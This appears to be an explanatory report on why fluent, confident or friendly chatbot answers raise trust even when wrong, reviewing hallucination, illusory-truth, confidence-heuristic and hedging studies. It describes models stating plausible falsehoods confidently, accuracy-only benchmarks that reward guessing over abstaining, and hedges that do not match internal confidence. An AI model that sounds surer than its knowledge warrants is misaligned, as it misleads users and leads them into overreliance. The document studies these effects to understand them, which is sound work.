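# Fluency, confidence and conversational style as drivers of trust in language models

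## Background: why readers judge an answer by how it sounds

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about medicine, law, programming and other subjects, and often can't easily check the answers. They then judge an answer partly by its fluency, confident tone, length, formatting and friendliness, and even by how the text arrives on the screen. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how much these features raise people's trust, and whether they raise it as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

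A *surface cue* is a feature of an answer's writing or delivery that can change without changing what the answer claims. "The bridge opened in 1932" makes the same claim in a bullet point or a paragraph, with or without a cheerful greeting before it. Words of doubt are a borderline case, since "it probably opened in 1932" is a weaker claim. They still count as cues here because a writer can add or remove them without changing the date.

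### How a model writes a sentence

A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text.

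The plain-language guide *Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops just before the year. If the model fills in 1776, it has stated a fact. The same process sometimes produces a "fluent-sounding" continuation that is false, which people in the field call a *hallucination*.

A language model can write fluently even when its facts are wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) links this to the training text, which contains many examples of fluent language but no labels marking statements as true or false. Errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow, because both follow consistent patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so training on other pets' birthdays does not help a model predict it.

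In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that, in a simplified setting, a model fresh from pretraining should get a given kind of fact wrong at least roughly as often as such facts appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. Grammar, spelling and politeness are all learnable, so a model can learn the manner of a knowledgeable answer more easily than much of its content.

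*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three chatbots, in May 2025, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were wrong, but each title is plausible for a computer science dissertation, and nothing in the wording would alert a reader who didn't already know the answer. A model may well have some usable information about how likely it is to be wrong, since researchers have found such signals both in models' internal activity and in their replies to direct questions, but that information may not show in the prose.

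Later stages of training are supposed to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its 2025 model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, also from 2025, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

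Developers usually also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a second model imitating them, rate highly. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that reduce false statements. But if the ratings depend on surface cues, the training can also strengthen those cues.

### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

In everyday speech, people use "trust" both for what they feel about a machine and for what they do with it. Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, in their widely cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. In this report, *trust* means a user's attitude that a system or an answer is dependable. *Reliance* means acting on an answer, for example by adopting it as one's own, and *overreliance* means adopting an answer that is wrong.

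People usually use the machines they trust, but not always. Operators may trust a machine and still leave it switched off because they have no time to engage it, or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Risk also affects the decision. Some researchers define trust as an attitude, and others as an intention to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us*, a paper comparing the two definitions, connects them by describing the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. A participant in the survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, described something similar, trusting the chatbot's information "100%" where a mistake would be harmless but "more like 70-80%" where it had to be right. So an experiment in which people rate an answer as more trustworthy does not by itself show that they would act on it.

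People can trust a system too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system alone for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. More trust can therefore be better or worse judgement, depending on how well it matches the quality of what people are trusting. Describing that match requires three more terms.

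*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If someone says "70% sure" about a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be right. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. It is closely related to Lee and See's "resolution", which is how precisely trust separates more capable automation from less capable automation. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that people judge correct.

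An invented example separates how an answer sounds from whether it is right. A reader sees ten answers, five right and five wrong, and estimates how likely each one is to be right. A second reader with the same knowledge sees the same ten answers after an editor has smoothed the prose.

| Answer | In fact | Confidence, plain wording | Confidence, polished wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 75% | 95% |
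| 2 | right | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 55% | 75% |
| 5 | wrong | 45% | 65% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 60% |
| 7 | wrong | 35% | 55% |
| 8 | right | 30% | 50% |
| 9 | wrong | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | wrong | 20% | 40% |

Polish adds 20 points to the confidence in every answer, raising the average from 45.5% to 65.5%. Half the answers are still wrong, so calibration gets worse. Discrimination doesn't change, because in both columns the right answers average 17 points more than the wrong ones, and the right answer has the higher number in 19 of the 25 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

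Suppose both readers accept any answer they put above 50%. The first accepts three right answers and one wrong one, while the second accepts four right answers and three wrong ones. The second reader's false positive rate is 60%, three times the first's 20%, although both rank the answers equally well. A study that reported only average trust would show a substantial rise in trust but not the rise in false positives.

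### When a cue is worth following

Readers who cannot check an answer's content have to judge it by other signs, and they reasonably use those that have accompanied knowledge in the past. Checking also seems to be uncommon. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. The true share of checking may be higher, since the records don't include checks made outside the chat.

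Goldman (2001), a philosopher, asked in *Experts* how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past track records. A person reading a single chatbot answer often has little more than the arguments in it, and a novice who cannot assess those directly can only observe how well the speaker argues. Goldman allowed that a quick, smooth reply to an opponent may suggest that the speaker has already thought the matter through, but he considered this a weak sign because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression through "stylistic polish".

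How weak is a question of arithmetic. Imagine a hundred people, of whom fifty know the answer to some question, so that before reading anything one gives each a 50% chance of knowing. Suppose that 80% of those who know write fluently about it, and 30% of those who do not. Then 40 of the knowledgeable people write fluently and so do 15 of the others. Of the 55 fluent writers, 40 know the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it this way:

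P(knows | fluent) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

Fluency raises the chance that a writer knows the answer from 50% to about 73%. Clumsy writing lowers it to 22%, since only 10 of the 45 clumsy writers know the answer. A reader in this population who uses fluency to judge whether a writer knows the answer is reasoning well.

If a source writes fluently whether or not it has the answer, both percentages become 100, the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), and the reader is back at 50%. Fluency then shouldn't change the reader's estimate at all, and it barely changes it when the source is almost always fluent. With 99% and 97% in place of 80% and 30%, the chance rises only to about 50.5%.

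The cue's strength as evidence depends only on the ratio between the two percentages. This is called *cue validity*, meaning how strongly a cue is actually associated with correctness in a given setting. It can differ between settings, so a reader who learned from people that good prose goes with knowledge may apply the 80 and the 30 to a machine for which they are false. A similar condition applies to a related cue, the felt ease of taking in a statement. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) uses Bayes' theorem to show that this ease is a reliable guide to truth provided that most of the statements a person has met are true.

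Researchers have since measured cue validity (how well a feature such as writing style predicts quality) in places where language models changed it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers that scientists had posted online from 2023 onwards and checked which had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. It used a statistical detector to separate papers with signs of model-written text from the rest. More complex writing (longer sentences, longer words) was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without those signs, but a lower chance among papers with them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

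In the terms of the example, the ratio had fallen below one, so readers should have counted complex prose against a paper. The data do not establish why. The detector was run only on abstracts and will have missed carefully edited text, the scientists who used models may have differed from the rest in other ways, and reviewers may have marked papers down because the prose sounded machine-made.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that a cue employers used to judge applicants lost its predictive value on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small jobs. The cue was mainly how closely an application for a coding job was tailored to the job. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for about $26 less. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it took effort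 and predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job successfully. For jobs posted from late March 2024, tailoring no longer predicted success, but employers still valued it at about $15. They had placed no measurable value on general writing quality even before language models.

Whether a reader relies on cues depends on the situation. Psychologists of persuasion describe two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. The best-known version, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, calls them the central and peripheral routes. On the central route, people examine the reasons, compare them with what they know and look for gaps. On the peripheral route, they judge by cues such as the speaker's manner, the length of the message or how many people seem to agree. The model predicts that people take the central route when they have both the motivation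 and the ability to think the matter through. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often lacks the ability, and someone asking about something trivial lacks the motivation. The routes are better seen as the ends of a scale, because a careful reader may also treat a cue as one piece of evidence among several. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) place most trust in chatbots near the peripheral end and name fluent, coherent language first among its causes, though they draw on other people's research and ran no experiment of their own.

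## Fluent prose and the feeling of truth

Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or understanding something *processing fluency*. People notice differences in it even when they can't say what causes them. Familiar words, simple sentences, clear type and having encountered the same statement before all increase it. Processing fluency is a common explanation of why smooth prose might make a claim seem truer, and the basic experiments on it predate chatbots.

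The explanation has three steps. First, some property of a text makes it easier to process. The reader then feels this ease, usually as a vague sense that the sentence sounds right, and seldom as a thought about its typeface or vocabulary. Finally, the reader attributes the feeling to something and, because its cause isn't obvious, tends to choose whatever they are judging at the time. Someone deciding whether a claim is true takes the ease as a sign of truth, while someone deciding whether an author is clever takes it as a sign of ability. This last step is the *fluency heuristic*, and it can lead to mistakes because the ease may come only from good printing.

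The term "fluency heuristic" also has a narrower meaning in research on quick decisions. If someone has to say which of two cities is larger and recognises both names, the heuristic is to pick the one they recognised sooner. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) examined whether speed of recognition tracks quantities such as the populations of American cities, the revenues of German companies and the sales of recording artists. The broader sense is relevant to chatbot answers, whereas this one concerns how fast a name comes to mind and has little to do with prose.

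### Repetition, colour and rhyme

The oldest of the experiments varied repetition and left the wording alone. In Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino's *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), students attended three sessions, two weeks apart. At each session they judged whether 60 statements were true or false, marking how sure they felt on a seven-point scale. These covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and were plausible but obscure enough that few students would know the answers. Some statements appeared in every session, and the others were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while the ratings of the new ones stayed the same.

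Ratings rose for false statements as well as true ones. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*. Polish has a similar effect in the invented table of ten answers.

Hasher and colleagues explained the result by frequency, proposing that people judge whether a plausible statement is true partly by how often they have met it. As Bernstein (2005) points out, they did not describe it in terms of processing fluency, and the experiment could not have shown that fluency was responsible. A student who half remembers a statement might reason that it must have come from somewhere, perhaps a second source. Bacon (1979) found that people believed statements more when they thought they had seen them before, whether or not they had. That finding fits an explanation based on remembering about as well as one based on fluency.

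The effect extends beyond obscure trivia. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted what participants demonstrably knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. In the later paper *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested whether repetition also increases belief in obvious falsehoods. From a simulation and a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers file before collecting data), they concluded that it increases belief in all kinds of statement, though the measured effect is largest for ambiguous ones.

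Both halves of that conclusion can be true because a person's belief in a statement can grow without changing their verdict on it. If a person calls a statement true whenever their belief in it passes some midpoint, and repetition raises belief in every statement by the same small amount, then a statement just below the midpoint would often cross it. "The Earth is a perfect square" is so far below the midpoint that the same increase would not change the verdict. Plausible errors, such as the chatbots' titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, are near the midpoint for a reader who doesn't know the real answer, so a small increase in belief would change the most verdicts on statements like these.

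In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested ease of reading separately from memory by varying the colour of statements that participants had not been shown before. They gave 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the easier-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the others at about chance level. Colour has no bearing on whether Osorno is in Chile, and participants had no earlier session to remember, so the result favours ease of reading as at least part of the cause.

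The effect of colour was small, though, with a *d* of 0.13, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. For repetition, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found a *d* of 0.49. If the ratings follow bell curves, a *d* of 0.49 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A *d* of 0.13 gives about 54%. Either repetition makes a statement much easier to process than good contrast does, or it also works partly through memory. Colour contrast is the purest demonstration of the fluency heuristic, but its effect is one of the weakest, so legibility alone would not explain a large effect of writing style on trust.

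Rhyme is closer to style in the ordinary sense. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) collected unfamiliar rhyming sayings and rewrote each to remove the rhyme but keep the meaning, changing "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", for example. Participants saw one version of each saying and judged how accurately it described human behaviour. They rated the rhyming originals as more accurate, but the advantage shrank when the experimenters told them to distinguish a saying's claim from its poetic qualities. This is some evidence for the third step of the explanation, because the warning left the rhyme in place and changed only how people were likely to interpret it.

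### Long words and the author's intelligence

Oppenheimer (2006) studied what readers conclude about a text's author, whereas the experiments above had people judge statements. Most undergraduates he surveyed admitted to choosing more complicated words to seem intelligent, and he tested whether this worked.

In one experiment, he took application essays for a graduate programme and replaced words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less inclined readers were to admit the applicant. In another, readers saw one of two published translations of the same passage by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation thought the author was more intelligent, whether or not they knew who he was. He also replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, and readers of the simplified version thought better of its author.

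Needlessly long words might lower an author's standing for reasons other than difficulty. They can look pretentious, or a word taken from a thesaurus may not quite fit. So Oppenheimer also kept the words the same and changed the font. Readers judged the author of a text in a hard-to-read font to be less intelligent. A last experiment used faint printing, as if the printer were low on toner. Readers could see why the text was hard to read and that the author was not to blame, and they overcorrected, judging the faint text more favourably than the normal one.

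These results seem to conflict with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that scientific papers with complex writing were more likely to be published, as long as the text showed no signs of a language model. But those papers differed in content as well as wording, and a scientist with a complicated result may need complicated sentences. Oppenheimer kept the content roughly the same and only made the text harder to read. Complex writing can therefore be a valid sign of good work across a whole literature and still count against an author who uses it to make a simple point.

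"Fluent" often means eloquent, but the psychological experiments concern processing fluency, which is how easily a reader can take in the text. A chatbot's long, graceful sentence may be eloquent and still fairly hard to read.

### What weakens or reverses the effect

How easy a statement is to process seems to matter mostly in comparison with the statements around it. Dechêne and colleagues (2009) found the usual illusory truth effect when people judged a mixture of repeated and new statements, but not when a list contained only one kind. If this carries over to prose, someone who reads only smooth chatbot answers should get little extra feeling of truth from any one of them, and the smoothness would also be weaker evidence of which answers are true. The effect should be strongest when people read smooth and clumsy texts together, such as a chatbot's reply and a hastily typed forum post.

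The link between ease and truth also appears to depend on learning. Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two have usually gone together in their experience. To test this, Unkelbach trained participants, with feedback, on statements where the easily readable ones tended to be false. When participants then judged new statements, the usual effect reversed, and they were less likely to call a statement true if it was easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach later developed this explanation into their argument about when the feeling of ease is a reliable guide to truth.

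This is encouraging because it suggests that the heuristic isn't a fixed flaw. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found limits to this retraining. They taught people to associate ease with falsehood, creating the ease through repetition in some cases and colour contrast in others. The association with truth was harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition. In a second experiment, which varied colour and repetition independently, people who had learned from the colours to distrust ease did not apply the lesson to repeated statements.

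If people were simply reinterpreting a general feeling of ease, what they learned about one source of it, colour or repetition, should have transferred to the other. It didn't, which suggests that people learn about particular kinds of ease, or that repetition also creates a sense of familiarity that colour doesn't. Chatbot users who learn to distrust polished sentences might therefore be no more sceptical of a claim that has become familiar from several conversations. Unkelbach's participants also learned from feedback, and people who seldom check a chatbot's answers get much less of it.

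One popular extension of the research has failed. It proposed that if easy reading encourages people to accept things quickly, difficult reading might encourage them to think. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students given a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for those given a clear font.

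Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) then combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 participants. The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. The researchers also looked for particular groups or settings in which the fonts might help and found none.

This failure does not refute the illusory truth effect, which is supported by a different and much larger set of experiments. People can find a clear statement a little more believable even if hard-to-read type doesn't improve their reasoning. But the failure leaves little reason to expect that making a chatbot's answers harder to read would reduce overreliance by making users more careful.

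### Fluent and curt chatbots

A chatbot's answer may run to many paragraphs with reasons and references, while a trivia statement is one sentence long. The extra material can make the answer feel right, but it can also reveal an error. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. The evaluators often merged correctness, relevance and consistency into an overall impression shaped by form and fluency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and judged well-formed answers credible despite mistakes.

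The fluency heuristic would predict this result, but the study did not test the heuristic. The tasks and the scoring method both changed from round to round, with scoring moving from rating scales to checklists, and either change could have affected how people judged. The researchers also did not vary the wording of an answer while keeping its content fixed, so the study does not show how people would have judged the same mistakes in clumsier prose.

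"Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination", a 2026 study from Radboud University, varied both the wording and the accuracy of chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot's language was either fluent or curt, and its information was either correct or hallucinated. Participants had first passed a quiz on the subject. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt system that gave correct answers.

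The quiz makes this more striking, because these readers had some chance of catching the errors. They may still not have known the particular facts the chatbot got wrong, since someone can pass a quiz on Tolkien and be unsure of the genealogy of the kings of Gondor. The finding about saris and kilts also shows that people can fail to use relevant knowledge they have.

The headline comparison is easy to over-read, however, because it compares a fluent, wrong chatbot with a curt, correct one, which differ in both fluency and correctness. If the two receive equal ratings, then making a curt, wrong chatbot fluent changes its rating as much as making it correct does. The comparison does not show how large that change is. The following ratings are invented, on a seven-point scale, and both columns fit the comparison equally well.

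| Chatbot | Readers notice both | Readers notice neither much |
|---|---|---|
| Curt and wrong | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Fluent and wrong | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Curt and correct | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Fluent and correct | 6.5 | 4.4 |

Readers in the left-hand column are good at noticing errors. When two chatbots have the same style, they rate the correct one two points higher, and they misjudge only when a smooth chatbot competes with a brusque one. Readers in the right-hand column barely react to errors or to fluency. The first group would be fairly safe with a single chatbot whose style never changes, because style couldn't mislead them about which of its answers to believe, while the second group would be at risk of believing errors from any chatbot. Only comparisons between chatbots with the same style can distinguish these cases. The phrase "just as highly" also covers a range of possibilities, because a small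 study can miss a real difference.

Even if fluent wording has a large effect, processing fluency might not be the cause. Suppose someone asks who becomes king of Gondor. A curt chatbot might reply, "Aragorn." A more eloquent one might reply, "That would be Aragorn, the ranger whom the hobbits first meet as Strider, and who turns out to be Isildur's heir. I'm happy to tell you more about him!" The second answer is friendlier and many times longer. It also makes two further claims that a knowledgeable reader can recognise as correct, so the answers differ in more than surface cues. And the second answer takes more effort to read than a single name.

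It is hard to compare eloquent and curt replies without also varying length and friendliness, because a curt reply is by nature short and rather brusque. Length, a sure tone and friendliness may each influence readers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more even when it was wrong. The Radboud result is therefore better evidence that a chatbot's overall manner can make up for false content than that ease of reading does so.

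An experiment that tested only ease of reading would look more like Oppenheimer's. It would vary how familiar the words are and how simple the sentences are, while keeping the claims, word count, greeting and degree of certainty the same. It would also have to check that the supposedly fluent version was easier to read, by timing readers or asking them. Judging by the results for the coloured statements, ease could well have only a small effect on perceived truth.

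Participants in the Radboud study rated conversations about a fantasy story, where believing a mistake does no harm. Their ratings are evidence about trust, but they don't show whether participants would have relied on the eloquent chatbot's advice about a medicine.

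## Assertive tone and expressed doubt

"The bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge definitely opened in 1932" are about equally easy to read, so processing fluency should have little effect on which one readers believe. But the second sounds surer, and people tend to take a speaker's certainty as evidence of knowledge, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This often works among people because someone who knows the answer usually sounds surer than someone who is guessing, although the link can be weak. A language model, however, can add "definitely" to a guess just as easily as to a fact.

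Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested for this heuristic by having college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and might say 95% when 70% was justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They also thought this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. A confident manner may therefore distort people's impression of a speaker's record, which is the evidence they need to recognize overconfidence.

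Evidence is mixed on whether careful thinkers are immune to the appeal of confidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard liked the overconfident adviser more. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation left little room for doubt. The two traits differ, since a person can enjoy thinking and still seldom question a first impression.

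### When overconfidence backfires

Confidence can also count against a speaker who makes a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), with two experiments that Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript, in which a witness was either sure or unsure and gave either the right or the wrong time for a theft. Students found the sure witness more credible than the unsure one when neither made an error, and less credible when both did. In the second, 103 people heard about two witnesses who disagreed over a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they favoured the unsure one.

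In MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's (2008) explanation, listeners without other information assume that confidence is a valid cue. Once they see how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they judge the speaker by that match instead. This correction requires listeners to find out about the error, which the students could see in the transcript.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, removed that advantage. Their participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an estimate from an adviser, and could then revise their guess. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. In the second of two studies, with 377 participants, some people learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could pay to find out.

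With free feedback, people rated the confident but inaccurate adviser least credible, and the adviser's accuracy determined how far they moved their guesses. Without feedback, they moved on average 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to an unsure one's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference then, because people had no way to judge it.

The group that could buy feedback is the most like a chatbot's users. Feedback cost one lottery ticket, and the most anyone could earn on a photograph was two. Of the people with an unsure adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one, so confidence made people less likely to check the advice. It also made the advice more persuasive to people who never bought feedback. A confident adviser moved their guesses 83% of the way towards the advice, compared with 42% for an unsure one.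 Among buyers, confidence made no difference, but they chose to buy feedback and may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Chatbot users have to spend time to find out whether an answer was right, and nobody tells them afterwards if it was wrong. The chat records that Biswas and Lin examined suggest that most users don't ask for evidence or dispute an answer in their next message. They may discover an error weeks later, when they no longer remember how sure the chatbot sounded, or they may never discover it. Under these conditions, a model loses little credibility by overstating its certainty.

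### Confident and doubtful chatbots

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential experiment on chatbots, tested the effects of expressing doubt. In this preregistered study, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Its answers expressed no doubt, doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...").

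First-person doubt lowered people's confidence in the system, made them agree with its answers less often, and made their own answers more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to reduced overreliance, though participants still adopted some wrong answers. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't establish that the two wordings differ, because a nonsignificant effect can be nearly as large as a significant one. One possible reason for any difference is that "it's not clear", unlike "I'm not sure", can describe the state of medical knowledge rather than the system.

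Microsoft, where Kim did most of the work as an intern, has since covered first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance. In that guidance, it warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

How much people rely on an answer depends a good deal on the exact phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced by "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Reliance fell to 16% with "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" and 4% with "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which would be consistent with 25 judgements per phrase, so a four-point gap could come from a single person. The drop from the confident phrases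 to the doubtful ones is far too large to explain that way.

Taken literally, "I'm not 100% sure" is what someone who is 95% sure should say, but people relied on answers introduced this way only 4% of the time, the same rate as for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's". Both full phrases contain "maybe", which could account for most of the effect. Still, readers seem to have responded more to whether doubt was expressed than to how much. "I would answer it's", which expresses neither certainty nor much doubt, had a 68% reliance rate, so people didn't need reassurance before they relied on an answer.

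A confident tone could also affect how closely people read. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each, consisting of a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had planted an error by leaving out a step the verdict depended on, contradicting an earlier step, or inventing a detail not in the picture.

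They then varied the tone by swapping a few words. Hedged versions used words like "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used "definitely" and "it is evident that". The versions differed in length by only one or two words or word pieces on average. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

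| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, but their agreement and trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone reduces scrutiny.

The first column appears to include people who saw sound reasoning. Participants reported an error in 39% of the chains with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of 58%. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains. The average across the three tones is 46%, which is closer to the 48% for all four kinds of chain than to the 58% for flawed chains alone. So the fall under a confident tone could partly reflect fewer false alarms, with people less ready to report any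 error. The effect was largest for missing steps, which were real errors, so people probably did overlook more of them. The averages don't show whether people became worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

It is also unsurprising that trust stayed level. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.13 points higher than those who caught it. If missing an error raises trust by that much, a 6.5-percentage-point drop in detection would raise average trust by about 0.07 points. The margin of error on each average was about 0.18 points, so the study could easily have missed such a change.

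The verdict influenced participants much more than the tone did. When sound reasoning led to the verdict listed as correct in the source of the scenarios, 4% of participants said the reasoning contained an error, compared with 27% when it led to the opposite verdict. Participants apparently took a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. People are more likely to do this with moral questions than with factual ones, so the result may not apply to someone asking a chatbot for the date of a treaty.

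### Whether a model's hedges carry information

A few words of doubt can sharply reduce how much readers rely on an answer. Those words can help readers only if the model uses them more often when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a way to measure whether a model's wording is *faithful*, meaning that its decisiveness matches the model's internal confidence. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give a claim based only on how it is worded, so "he was born in 1961" scores near 1 and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" scores lower. A second language model assigns the decisiveness score, and Yona and colleagues found that its scores broadly agreed with people's.

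To estimate internal confidence, they put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the first. If 5 of the 20 give a different year, confidence is 0.75. The score for an answer is then

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the answer

Suppose an answer makes two claims about Barack Obama. It states flatly that he is an American politician, with decisiveness and confidence both at 1. It then gives his birth year with a decisiveness of 0.5. The model gave the same year in 18 of 20 further attempts, so its confidence is 0.9. The score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, so an answer loses points for expressing too much doubt as well as too little. Here the gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, and the answer scores 0.8.

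A model that is nearly always confident could get a high score by never hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges gets a score equal to its confidence on each question, so its average is 0.5.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions. They scored how well each model's wording matched its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Instructions to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged when they were confident and spoke decisively when they were not.

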